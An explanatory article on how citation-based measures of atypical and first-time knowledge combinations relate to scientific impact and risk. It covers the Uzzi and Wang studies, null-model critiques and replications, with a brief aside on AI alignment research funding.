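# Unusual combinations of knowledge and the high-risk, high-impact pattern of novel research

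## What is an unusual combination of knowledge, and why might it matter?

A piece of research contains an unusual combination of knowledge when it brings together ideas, methods or tools that researchers seldom combine. Economists and sociologists have long suspected that such combinations produce a large share of important discoveries, along with much wasted effort. They can now test this on millions of scientific papers, using databases that record what each paper cites. The answer matters to anyone who chooses which research to do or fund, because research that usually fails but occasionally succeeds hugely needs to be handled differently from research that reliably produces small gains.

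### New ideas from old ones

The suspicion that unusual combinations of knowledge matter rests on the theory that new ideas come from recombination, which means joining existing pieces of knowledge. In 1911, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that economies develop when someone carries out "new combinations" of materials and forces that are already available. Later writers applied the idea to invention and science.

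Microscopy provides a clear example. To map how neurons connect, a biologist needs images detailed enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres through a block of tissue. Electron microscopes had the resolution, but the standard method required someone to cut hundreds of fragile slices, handle each one and line up the distorted images afterwards. Denk and Horstmann (2004), in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure*, put a microtome, the slicing tool, inside the microscope. The microscope images the top of the block, a diamond knife shaves off a layer 50 to 70 nanometres thick, and the microscope then images the newly exposed surface. Because the block stays in place, successive images line up to within about 10 nanometres.

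Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, use Denk and Horstmann's instrument, a microtome inside an electron microscope's chamber, as their model of a new combination, since both components already existed. But Denk and Horstmann credit a researcher named Leighton with building a microtome inside a microscope chamber several decades earlier. That version was of limited use because Leighton had to take the sample out again to coat it with a conducting layer, and digital imaging was in its infancy. By 2004, some microscopes could tolerate a little gas in the chamber, which neutralises the charge the electron beam leaves on an uncoated sample, and computers could handle the images.

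In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of growth around that gap between having an idea and using it. He compared producing ideas to plant breeding, where a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Because *n* ideas make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the number of possible crosses grows much faster than the stock of ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from the research digest New Things Under the Sun, works through an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. Most are useless (the essay suggests chicken ice cream), but if 1% work, the stock rises to 149 ideas, which make 6,076 untried pairs. By the sixth round there are 153 million untried pairs. At a million dollars a test, trying them all would cost about seven times the United States' GDP in 2020. Weitzman concluded that growth is eventually limited more by the effort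 of turning possible ideas into usable ones than by a shortage of ideas.

The theory may be hard to refute, because one can describe almost any idea, after the fact, as a mixture of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues claim less than the theory's boldest form. They allow that some breakthroughs come about in other ways, and that plenty of new combinations lead nowhere. Researchers can test the narrower claim that work joining rarely connected pieces turns out differently from work joining commonly connected ones.

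### Reference lists as traces

Nearly every scientific paper lists the earlier work behind it, which gives indirect evidence of what the researcher had in mind. The list can also reflect knowledge built into equipment and materials, since these usually have papers of their own to cite. Two works appearing in the same list is some evidence that the author brought them together. To look for patterns across millions of papers, researchers usually treat each journal as a stand-in for an area of knowledge. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) defends this shortcut as transparent, easy to interpret and feasible to compute.

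Denk and Horstmann's paper cites 19 journals in the database that Wang and colleagues used, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs had never been cited together in the earlier papers on record. All nine pair *Nature Materials*, a journal of materials science and physics, with a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. This is roughly what one would expect from a paper about an instrument that applied engineering to the study of brain tissue.

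References are an incomplete record of the knowledge behind a paper. Scientists don't cite skills they learned at the bench, and the databases omit most books. Authors also choose which sources to show. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the newly invented calculus helped Newton find the laws of gravitation, but he presented them in accepted geometry. A reader who judged the *Principia* by its visible sources would have thought it more conventional than it was.

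### Rare, first-time and interdisciplinary

People often use "novel", "unusual" and "interdisciplinary" as if they meant the same thing. They come apart easily.

An atypical combination is a pair of journals that papers cite together less often than would be expected by chance. The pair need not be new. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced this measure in 2013. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review*, which were cited together 2,226 times. About 3,779 times would be expected by chance, so the pair is atypical. *Nature* and the *Journal of Climate* were cited together 2,720 times, but only 1,392 would be expected by chance, so that pair is conventional.

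A first-time combination is a pair of journals that no earlier paper cited together. Wang and colleagues built their measure on such pairs, and the microscopy paper has nine of them. "First" means first in the database. The physical combination can be decades older than the pair of citations, as with Leighton's instrument.

Interdisciplinary research draws on several disciplines, whether or not their combination is new. Biochemists, for example, routinely use biology and chemistry together, which is not an unusual combination. A mathematician who connects two rarely combined branches of mathematics may be making a very unusual combination within a single discipline.

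None of these labels guarantees that the ideas are far apart. Mukherjee and colleagues found their *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* pair in the references of a geography paper on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. The *Nature* article and one of the two *Monthly Weather Review* articles were both about cyclones in the western Pacific, so they were closely related even though their journals are an unlikely pair.

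### Citations, averages and hits

Researchers usually judge whether a combination succeeded by counting citations, a measure that exists for every paper. If later authors cite a paper, they presumably found a use for it. But citations are a rough measure, because authors also cite work to attack it or out of courtesy, and big fields produce more citations than small ones. The date of the count matters too. Denk and Horstmann's 2004 paper did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012, so a committee that looked it up in 2008 would have found it ranked lower.

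A few papers also receive a great many citations while most receive few, so the average is a poor guide to a typical paper or to the chance of an outstanding one. Researchers call a paper a hit if it ranks in the top 10%, 5% or 1% by citations, depending on the study. Two invented sets of ten papers show how poorly the average can indicate the chance of a hit.

| | Citations to each paper | Average | Median | Highest |
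|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Set B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 85 | 10 | 1.5 | 85 |

The two sets have the same average but differ in dispersion, the spread of outcomes around the average. The standard deviation is about 1 in set A and about 25 in set B. If you drew one paper at random from each set, the one from B would have fewer citations nine times in ten. But if a hit is a paper with 50 or more citations, only B contains one. If B's best paper had 65 citations instead of 85, B's average would fall to 8, below A's, but B would still have the only hit.

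A higher rate of hits does not by itself show that a kind of research is risky. Hits become more common if the impact of the whole group of papers shifts upwards, with no extra failures, or if it spreads out in both directions. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the bottom of the distribution as well as the top.

Whether a funder should prefer set B depends on what the research is for. The economist Charles Jones gives one reason to care mostly about the best results. In his model in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), each new combination is a draw from a range of qualities, and growth depends on the best draw so far. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* puts it, the light bulb mattered because it was better than the candle, and a merely adequate second lamp would have added little. On this view, nine duds waste only the time and money spent on them. The view suits fields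 where users can recognise the best result and drop the rest, but it fits less well in a clinic, where every patient gets some treatment and a bad one does harm.

### Exploring and exploiting

The organisation theorist James March (1991) gave this choice its usual names in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He called refining and carrying out what already works "exploitation", and search, experiment and risk-taking "exploration". The two compete for the same money and time. Returns from exploration are less certain, come later, and tend to occur further from the people who did the exploring.

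That last difference creates a trap, because practice at a familiar task makes success more likely, and success encourages more practice. An organisation that simply learns from experience will therefore drift towards exploitation. It can become so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse, because the organisation is still a beginner at it.

March also simulated a group of 50 people and a shared "code" of beliefs about a world made up of 30 either-or facts. Over time, people adopt the code's beliefs, and the code is updated to match the majority view among people who have more of the facts right than the code does. Eventually everyone agrees, though some of the shared beliefs may be wrong. The group ended up with the most knowledge when the code changed quickly and people conformed slowly, because the code can improve only by incorporating the views of people who still deviate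 from it. Conforming quickly benefits an individual but removes the disagreement the group needs to improve the code.

Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to science by treating the use of existing knowledge in familiar ways as exploitation and in new ways as exploration. This gives a reason to expect unusual combinations to look more like set B than set A. The match is loose, though, because cautious work may still cite two unusual sources, and a researcher can take risks within a single field.

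### The burden of knowledge

The growth of knowledge may help explain why researchers don't combine distant fields more often, even if such combinations are promising. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that, because nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. They can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for new work, or specialize more narrowly, which leaves each of them able to do less alone and more dependent on a team.

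Jones illustrates the second response with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, according to the history Jones quotes.

By this argument, the two halves of a distant combination are increasingly known by different people. Someone has to notice that the halves fit together, but a specialist in one may never have heard of the other. Teams can partly solve this problem if someone knows whom to invite. Mukherjee and colleagues add that novel ideas are hard to absorb and explain, so even a successful combination may reach readers who can judge only one half of it.

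Jones's argument is about how hard it is to combine fields, and it leaves open whether doing so is valuable. Two fields may stay apart because combining them takes knowledge that hardly anyone has, in which case there could be good ideas that nobody has tried. They may also stay apart because people tried combining them, or briefly considered it, and saw that nothing would come of it. Readers can't tell from a reference list whether a missing combination is an untried good idea or a sensibly neglected bad one. Most disagreements over whether science needs more unusual combinations are ultimately about how many of each there are.

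### Why AI alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In practice, most of it concerns behaviour, because scientists still largely do not know what goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Funders in this field are already supporting distant combinations of knowledge. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute chose them from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives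 and information to AI systems. Part of their work concerns memory, since a developer can design an AI system to forget something, an option that economists who study people never had.

The argument for drawing on other fields is that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so alignment may need tools it does not yet have. UK AISI said in its call for proposals that it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks AI safety researchers "currently underrate". The institute believes that progress needs many disciplines. Citation records offer one way to test whether drawing on many disciplines helps research in general, though a heavily cited paper does not necessarily make AI systems safer.

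## Are papers with unusual references more likely to become hits?

They are, according to the best-known study, but the papers that did best had mostly conventional references. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined all 17.9 million research articles from 1950 to 2000 in the Web of Science, a large database of scholarly journals. Papers that mixed a few rarely paired sources into an otherwise familiar reference list were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to reach the top 5% by citations. Later studies found the same pattern in other databases. Critics doubt that it holds within each field, and the disagreement is mostly about what should count as a chance pairing.

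### Comparing real references with shuffled ones

Uzzi and colleagues explain their method with a 1980 chemistry paper on making five compounds found in cannabis. It cites 11 papers and a thesis. They leave out the thesis because the database doesn't cover it, and the 11 papers make 55 pairs. They then replace each cited paper with the journal that published it. Three of the 11 appeared in *Tetrahedron* and two in *Experientia*, so the list contains six *Tetrahedron*–*Experientia* pairs. The reference lists of all the papers published in 1980 contain 454 such pairs.

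A raw count like this means little, because widely cited journals often appear together by chance. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* had 469 pairs that year, nearly the same number, but both are cited much more heavily. To judge either count, researchers need to know how many pairs would arise by chance. Uzzi and colleagues estimated this with a null model, an artificial version of the data that lacks the pattern a researcher is looking for.

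They built it by swapping citations. Suppose a chemist writing in 1980 cites a 1975 article on alkaloids, and a sociologist writing in 1980 cites a 1975 article on marriage. The program can exchange the two, so that the chemist cites the article on marriage. It swaps only citations that match in both the citing year and the cited year. *Novelpy* (2022), which describes a software package for such measures, explains that a paper citing two articles from 1985 and one from 1987 still does so after the shuffle, but the journals can change. Each article also receives as many citations as before, in the same years. The shuffle removes any link between a paper's subject and the subjects of the works it cites.

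Uzzi and colleagues shuffled the database's 302 million citations in this way ten times, and counted the journal pairs in each shuffled version. They then gave every pair a z-score:

*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

"Expected" is the pair's average count in the ten shuffled versions, and the standard deviation is how much the count varied among them. For *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, the expected count was 256 and the standard deviation works out at about 9.2. The z-score is therefore (454 − 256) / 9.2, or about 21.5, which makes the pair conventional. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* were actually paired 469 times, far fewer than the expected 3,147, so the z-score is negative and the pair is atypical.

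The scores broadly match common sense. In every year from 1990 to 2000, more than 90% of the pairs in which both journals belonged to the same field scored above zero. About 60% of the pairs that crossed fields scored above zero. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* count as different fields in the database, but their score is 3,386 because geneticists often cite them together. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research*, by contrast, score −121.

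The size of a z-score is harder to interpret than its sign. In Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for 1995, *Nature* and *Geographical Analysis* appeared together 30 times against an expected 139, a shortfall of 78%. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* fell short by only 41%, but their z-score is −24.6, compared with −8.8 for the first pair. A z-score reflects how hard a gap is to explain by chance, and the same percentage gap is harder to explain by chance when the counts are large.

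High scores can also depend on very few appearances in the shuffled data. Two articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* appeared in the same reference list 402 times, against an expected 0.1, which gives a score of about 1,340. The expected figure is an average over ten shuffles, so the pair turned up only once in all ten. Had it turned up three times, the score would have been several hundred points lower. The pair is clearly conventional, but its exact rank among conventional pairs is partly due to chance.

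### Two scores for each paper

Every paper now has a list of z-scores, one for each of its journal pairs. Uzzi and colleagues use two numbers from this list, the median and the 10th percentile. The median describes the paper's typical pair, and a paper has high median conventionality if its median is in the top half of all papers. The 10th percentile describes its more unusual pairs. If it is below zero, the paper has tail novelty, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are rarer than chance would predict.

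"Low" conventionality is relative. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z-score above 99.5 and only 2.67% had one below zero, so nearly all papers in the less conventional half still relied mainly on pairs that are more common than expected by chance. Papers built mostly from atypical pairs are rare, so the study provides little evidence about them.

Tail novelty is much more common. About 41% of papers had it in the 1990s, and a few references can be enough to produce it. Each reference in a list of *n* belongs to *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/*n*. If the cannabis paper had cited one work that paired atypically with all the others, that work alone would have made 10 of the 55 pairs atypical, or 18%. In any list of fewer than 20 references, one such outlier is enough. In a list of 40, it takes three. The "intrusion" of unusual combinations that Uzzi and colleagues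 describe may therefore come from one or two surprising sources in a paper.

### Where the hits came from

Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations received in the eight years after publication. They sorted papers into four groups according to whether they had high median conventionality, tail novelty, both or neither. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues later nicknamed the groups in *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* (2015). They called papers with both features "Darwin's Tower", because Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with familiar facts about breeding dogs, cattle and birds. One paper in this group is a 1994 article on how organisations create knowledge, which cited 88 works and received 311 citations in eight years. The other groups are "Accepted Wisdom", "Avant-garde" and, for papers with neither feature, "Platypus".

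The table shows the results for papers published from 1990 to 2000. The last column gives each group's share of all hits, calculated from the group's size multiplied by its hit rate.

| Group | Share of papers | Hit rate (top 5%) | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality and tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11% | about 12% |
| High conventionality only | 44% | 5.82% | about 51% |
| Tail novelty only | 26% | 5.33% | about 28% |
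| Neither | 23% | 2.05% | about 9% |

The first group has easily the best hit rate, but 91% of its papers were not hits. It is also so small that a reader who followed only these papers would have missed seven hits in eight. About half of all hits came from papers that were conventional and had no unusual tail. (The shares are approximate. They imply that a third of papers had tail novelty, which is lower than the 41% that Uzzi and colleagues report elsewhere in the article.)

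The four hit rates reported by Uzzi and colleagues suggest that novelty and convention give separate advantages that simply add up, although they stress the mixture as though the two were especially powerful together. Among less conventional papers, those with tail novelty had a hit rate 3.28 percentage points higher than those without it, and among more conventional papers the difference was 3.29 points. High conventionality went with a hit rate about 3.8 points higher, whether or not a paper had tail novelty. A scientist who took from this study only the advice to cite unusual sources would miss the slightly larger advantage of conventionality.

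These comparisons could mislead, because papers in fields where everyone cites a lot are more likely to reach the top 5% of the whole database. Uzzi and colleagues therefore divided papers from the 1990s into 33 sets, by 11 levels of conventionality and three sizes of author team, and compared papers within the same subfield. In all 33 sets, papers with tail novelty were more likely to be hits than those without it. Controlling for the number of references made little difference. The chance of a hit rose with conventionality until around the 85th to 95th percentile, then fell somewhat.

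Papers with both features also had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s, and when a hit was defined as the top 1% or the top 10%. Defining the unusual tail by the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile gave similar results, but the link between tail novelty and hits disappeared at around the 30th percentile. Having a few unusual pairs was therefore associated with success, but there was no clear advantage once atypical pairs made up about a third of the list.

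These figures leave open whether papers with tail novelty also fail more often.

### Larger teams

Papers by teams were more likely to show tail novelty. Uzzi and colleagues found it in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of those by two, and 49.7% of those by three or more. Their widely quoted statement that teams are 37.7% more likely than solo authors to add novel combinations refers to the relative increase from the first figure to the last. The absolute difference is 13.6 percentage points. Median conventionality did not differ detectably between teams and individuals, so teams seem to add unusual sources without giving up the usual ones.

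This fits Jones's argument that specialists increasingly need one another to combine knowledge. But the percentages don't show that a solo author would write a more novel paper by recruiting two colleagues, because they pool all fields. A laboratory science in which everyone works in teams may also have different citing habits from history or mathematics.

Unusual references also can't fully explain why teams do better, because larger teams had more hits than smaller ones at almost every mixture of conventionality and novelty. Something else about teams helped, such as more labour or more people to publicise the work. Even so, team papers low in both conventionality and novelty had little impact.

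### What counts as chance?

The main objection to the study concerns its null model. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans raised it in a 2014 conference paper, *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*. They used Scopus, a rival database, and calculated the expected counts directly instead of shuffling citations. They too found that highly cited papers were more likely to have both features. But according to *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019), Boyack and Klavans also found strong effects from particular disciplines and journals. Twenty journals accounted for 15.9% of the pairs, and three multidisciplinary journals for 9.4% of the atypical pairs.

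General journals might distort this measure because of how the shuffle works. *Nature* publishes research on almost everything and receives a huge number of citations, so shuffling scatters it across reference lists in every field, including many specialties where real papers cite it less often. Pairing *Nature* with a specialist journal can therefore look atypical even when the two cited articles are on the same topic. Mukherjee and colleagues list four atypical pairs from the tropical cyclone paper described earlier, and three of them involve *Nature*. Some tail novelty may reflect little more than a citation to a prominent article in a general journal. If authors cite such articles more often in fast-moving areas, where papers also attract more citations, tail novelty would predict hits even without any unusual combination of ideas.

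Bradley and colleagues made the broader criticism that the shuffle ignores subject, whereas scientists mostly cite their own area. Papers in the physical sciences took about 80% of their references from the physical sciences, which supplied only about 35% of the references available. When they shuffled the whole database for 1985, the number of references on genetics and heredity in a set of applied physics papers rose from one to 1,496. The number of references on philosophy in papers on metabolism rose from one to 661.

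Almost any ordinary pair of references from within a field looks extremely conventional when compared with a null model that ignores disciplines. The original researchers knew that their model left disciplines out, and Mukherjee and colleagues say so in their 2015 paper. Researchers disagree about whether the omission is a fault.

To find out how much it matters, Bradley and colleagues assembled sets of papers in applied physics, immunology and metabolism from 1985, 1995 and 2005. They shuffled citations only within each set, so an immunology paper could receive a replacement reference only from the works that other immunology papers cited, which still included some work from outside the field. They also wrote a faster program. The original took 2,186 hours, about three months, to shuffle one year of the database ten times. Theirs took less than an hour, so they could base their expected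 counts on 1,000 shuffles.

The restricted shuffle matched real citation habits much better, cutting the error by roughly half or more on a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. It also changed which combinations counted as unusual. In immunology, the scores of 28.6% of journal pairs changed sign.

The pattern changed with these new scores. Among papers from 1995, those with high conventionality and no tail novelty had the best chance of reaching the top 1% in immunology and metabolism. At the top 10% threshold, they tied with papers that had both high conventionality and tail novelty. In applied physics, papers with tail novelty and low conventionality did best at both thresholds. Testing each feature separately gave similar results. In immunology and metabolism, conventionality was consistently associated with hits, while novelty was sometimes associated with more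 hits and sometimes with fewer. In applied physics, novelty was the better predictor of hits.

Even within one field, the group most likely to reach the top 10% changed from year to year. Among applied physics papers from 1995, 12.3% of those with tail novelty alone reached the top 10%, compared with 10.9% of those with both features. Papers with both features did better in 1985 (13.2% against 10.9%) and 2005 (11.4% against 10.7%), matching the pattern that Uzzi and colleagues had described.

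### Do the original field-by-field checks answer the criticism?

Uzzi and colleagues had already looked at 243 subfields separately. Papers with both tail novelty and high conventionality had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of them, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Papers with tail novelty but low conventionality came first in another 20.3%, so a group with tail novelty came first in about 85% of subfields. Papers with both features came last in 10.1%. Mukherjee and colleagues later studied geography, where only about a quarter of papers had tail novelty, and concluded that mixing novel and conventional combinations did not lead to high impact there.

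These checks compared papers only with others in the same subfield, so the result can't be due to some subfields citing more than others. But the z-scores still came from shuffling the whole database. If that shuffle mislabels ordinary immunology as conventional and a citation to *Nature* as novel, it does so in every subfield, and repeating the comparison 243 times doesn't remove the error.

On the other hand, Bradley and colleagues studied three sets of papers, and metabolism alone was not a narrow specialty, since it included more than a fifth of the database. A null model that fits better also isn't necessarily the right one, because a null model has to leave out whatever the researcher wants to detect. If it reproduced every real habit of citation, every pair would score near zero and nothing would count as novel. Bradley and colleagues accept that their restricted version may not be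 a reasonable model of how scientists cite either.

The two shuffles are better seen as tests of different kinds of rarity. Shuffling the whole database identifies pairs of journals that are rarely cited together in science as a whole, while shuffling within immunology identifies pairs that immunologists rarely cite together. A pair of immunology journals could therefore be conventional by the first test and atypical by the second. The first test is well suited to studying connections between distant fields. The second is better for judging whether immunologists would find a paper surprising, but the evidence by that test that surprising papers are more successful is weak.

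The pattern still holds across science as a whole, but the evidence doesn't support Uzzi and colleagues' claim that it is "nearly universal". A scientist can't assume that a mixture of references that succeeds on average across all of science will succeed in their own field.

### Replications in newer databases

The pattern across science as a whole has held up well. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) repeated the analysis on almost 38 million papers from a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s, the four groups were almost the same size as in the original study. Papers with both features again had the highest hit rate, though it was 7.85%, compared with 9.11% in the original. Ke and colleagues suggest this may be because their larger sample contains a different set of highly cited papers. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners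 and their Networks* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also reproduced the result using a third database, OpenAlex. Uzzi co-wrote that paper, so it is a less independent check.

Both replications shuffled citations across all of science, as the original study did. They show that the result was not a quirk of the Web of Science, but they have no bearing on the criticism from Bradley and colleagues, who don't dispute the calculation and got the original pattern when they shuffled the whole database with their own program.

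Researchers still use the scores widely, often without recalculating them. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), for example, takes them from a public dataset. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) also uses them, but sensibly adds a second measure of novelty that is adjusted for year and subfield. Both studies call a paper novel if it has tail novelty, whereas Tian and colleagues also require high conventionality. A third or more of all papers are novel by the first definition, but fewer than one in ten are by the second.

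The advantage may be shrinking. In the data that Ke and colleagues used, papers with both features had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, but the rate fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s. One explanation they offer is that ties to a field's established classics now matter more for becoming highly cited.

It is less clear whether unusual pairs are becoming rarer, as Mukherjee and colleagues concluded in 2015. The median z-score of a typical paper rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s. But z-scores tend to grow with the number of papers, even if citing habits stay the same, and the share of papers with tail novelty barely changed, from 40.8% to 40.7%. Mukherjee and colleagues also followed the atypical pairs in hit papers. On average, these pairs became conventional at a fairly steady rate, but over time it became more common for later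 authors to either use a pair until it was routine or almost never use it again.

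## Is novel work riskier, and how long does it wait for recognition?

Papers that make many first-time combinations are somewhat riskier than other papers, and their citation advantage takes about four years to appear. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked citations to 661,643 research articles for 15 years after their publication in 2001. They looked at both ends of the citation distribution, whereas Uzzi and colleagues had counted only highly cited papers and so couldn't tell whether unusual papers also failed more often.

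### Scoring first-time combinations

Wang and colleagues paired up the journals in each article's reference list and looked for pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They then estimated how difficult each new pair was to make. Two journals that have never been cited together can still be closely related if papers often cite each of them alongside the same third journal.

To measure this, they recorded how often papers from the previous three years had cited a journal together with every other journal. They compared the records of two journals by cosine similarity, which is 0 if the journals share no companions and 1 if they have the same companions in the same proportions. A paper's novelty score adds up the dissimilarity of its first-time pairs:

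novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all first-time pairs

In a small example of theirs, papers cited journal 1 three times with journal 3 and five times with journal 5. They cited journal 2 six times with journal 3, twice with journal 4 and three times with journal 5. With only these five journals, the similarity of journals 1 and 2 is

(3 × 6 + 5 × 3) / (√(3² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 / 40.8 ≈ 0.81

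The first paper to cite journals 1 and 2 together would therefore gain only 0.19 points. *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry* had a similarity of 0.12, so the first paper to cite both gained 0.88 points. That paper, published in 2001, showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps to switch genes off. Nine of its 861 journal pairs were new, giving it a total score of 6.89.

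Denk and Horstmann's microscopy paper, which also had nine first-time pairs, scored 8.99 in the 2016 working paper by Wang and colleagues. The two scores aren't comparable, because nearly every new pair in the working paper earned almost a full point, which made the score little more than a count of new pairs. The average similarity within the new pairs of highly novel papers was 0.0009 in the working paper and 0.13 in the version published in 2017.

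To remove trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues ignored the least-cited half of journals and counted a new journal pair only if another paper reused it within three years. The reuse requirement is awkward in a study of risk because it discards combinations that nobody took up. They report that their results held without it.

89% of papers had no first-time pair. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its subject category, and moderately novel if it had at least one first-time pair but a lower score. The median highly novel paper had seven first-time pairs, and the median moderately novel paper had one.

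### More hits and more failures

The table compares highly novel papers with papers that had no first-time pair, after adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. The odds of landing in the top or bottom tenth are relative to landing in the middle 80%.

| Difference for highly novel papers | 2016 working paper, as printed | 2016, recalculated from its regressions | 2017 article |
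|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations | +12.04% | +14% | +16% |
| Dispersion | +14.90% | +16% | +18% |
| Odds of the top tenth | +16.80% | +18% | +18% |
| Odds of the bottom tenth | +16.76% | +18% | +15% |
| Odds of the top 1% | +39.82% | +49% | +57% |

The working paper understates the odds because it reports regression coefficients as if they were percentages. A coefficient of 0.3982 multiplies the odds by *e*^0.3982, or 1.49, a 49% increase. The published article converts the coefficients correctly and also counts citations over 15 years instead of 14.

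Highly novel papers were therefore more common at both the top and the bottom of the citation ranking. The evidence is weaker at the bottom, where the standard error implies a range of roughly 3% to 28% for the increase in odds, compared with 12% to 24% at the top. The analysis of the bottom tenth also left out 50 subject categories in which more than a tenth of papers had no citations, because uncited papers could not be ranked against each other. Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they included these categories and chose uncited papers at random to make up the bottom tenth.

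Moderately novel papers showed no extra risk. Their dispersion matched that of papers with no new pair, and they were slightly more likely to land in the top tenth and slightly less likely to land in the bottom tenth. They made up more than nine in ten of the papers with any first-time pair, so new combinations are not riskier in general. The extra dispersion was also absent in the social sciences and the humanities, though the database covers those fields poorly.

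Atypical combinations seem less risky than first-time ones. When Wang and colleagues put an adapted version of the Uzzi measure into the same regressions, it was more weakly linked to dispersion than their own measure, but more strongly linked to reaching the top 1%.

### How much riskier?

An 18% increase in dispersion is hard to picture. In the statistical model that Wang and colleagues used, the variance of citations depends on the mean and on a dispersion parameter:

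variance = mean + dispersion × mean²

Suppose that ordinary papers in some field average 20 citations and have a dispersion of 1. Their variance is 20 + 1 × 20² = 420, so their standard deviation is about 20.5. Applying the published results for highly novel papers raises the mean to 23.1 and the dispersion to 1.18, which gives a standard deviation of about 25.6. (The working paper's figures give 24.5.) This increase is modest, and much smaller than the difference between the two invented sets of papers in the first section, whose standard deviations were 1 and 25.

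More than half of the increase in the standard deviation comes from the higher average. If the mean rose to 23.1 and the dispersion stayed at 1, the standard deviation would already be 23.6. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, raise this as a general objection to studies of variance, because in many natural and social systems groups with higher averages also vary more. The model already allows the spread to grow with the mean, and there is still extra dispersion, so the objection doesn't overturn the result. But the standard deviation in this example rises only from 102% to 110% of the average.

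The figure of 57% higher odds can also mislead, because even highly novel papers rarely reach the top 1% of their field. Before any adjustment, 3.14% of them did, compared with 0.90% of papers without a new pair. Much of that gap probably reflects longer reference lists, since papers with more references have more chances for a new pair and also tend to have more citations. For a paper that would otherwise have a 0.90% chance, 57% higher odds mean a chance of about 1.4%.

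Some of the value of novel papers may lie in the later work that builds on them. Among papers with equal citation counts, highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a paper that reached the top 1%.

### Patents

In a 2001 study of patents, Lee Fleming treated the technology subclasses listed on each patent as its components, and rated a combination as familiar if inventors had used it often and recently. According to Wang and colleagues, Fleming found that patents with unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more.

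Li and colleagues say the same study, of 17,264 US patents, showed that wider recombination brought more citations. The two descriptions may concern different things, because a patent can span many categories that inventors routinely combine. Li and colleagues also cite a later study by Jasjit Singh and Fleming of more than 500,000 patents, which linked combinations across categories with a greater spread in citation counts. Wang and colleagues note that Fleming, in a 2007 article on breakthroughs, measured inventors' creativity by first-time combinations of subclasses.

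Studies of scientific papers also disagree about whether novel work receives more citations on average. Wang and colleagues mention a study of biochemistry in which papers that introduced new chemicals or new links between them received more citations on average and varied more, and a study of biomedical papers in which unusual pairs of subject headings were associated with fewer citations. The wider spread in citations is the more consistent finding. Whether novelty also lowers the average seems to depend on the field and the measure.

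### The first few years

Early citation counts are misleading for novel papers. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis of the top 1% for every citation window from one to 15 years, counting 2001 as the first year. The table compares novel papers' odds of reaching the top 1% with those of otherwise similar papers without a new pair.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
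|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 5 | 17% higher | no clear difference |
| 9 | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

A committee that ranked these papers after two years would have concluded that novelty was a handicap. Although the moderately novel papers were less risky than the highly novel ones, they took longer to recover.

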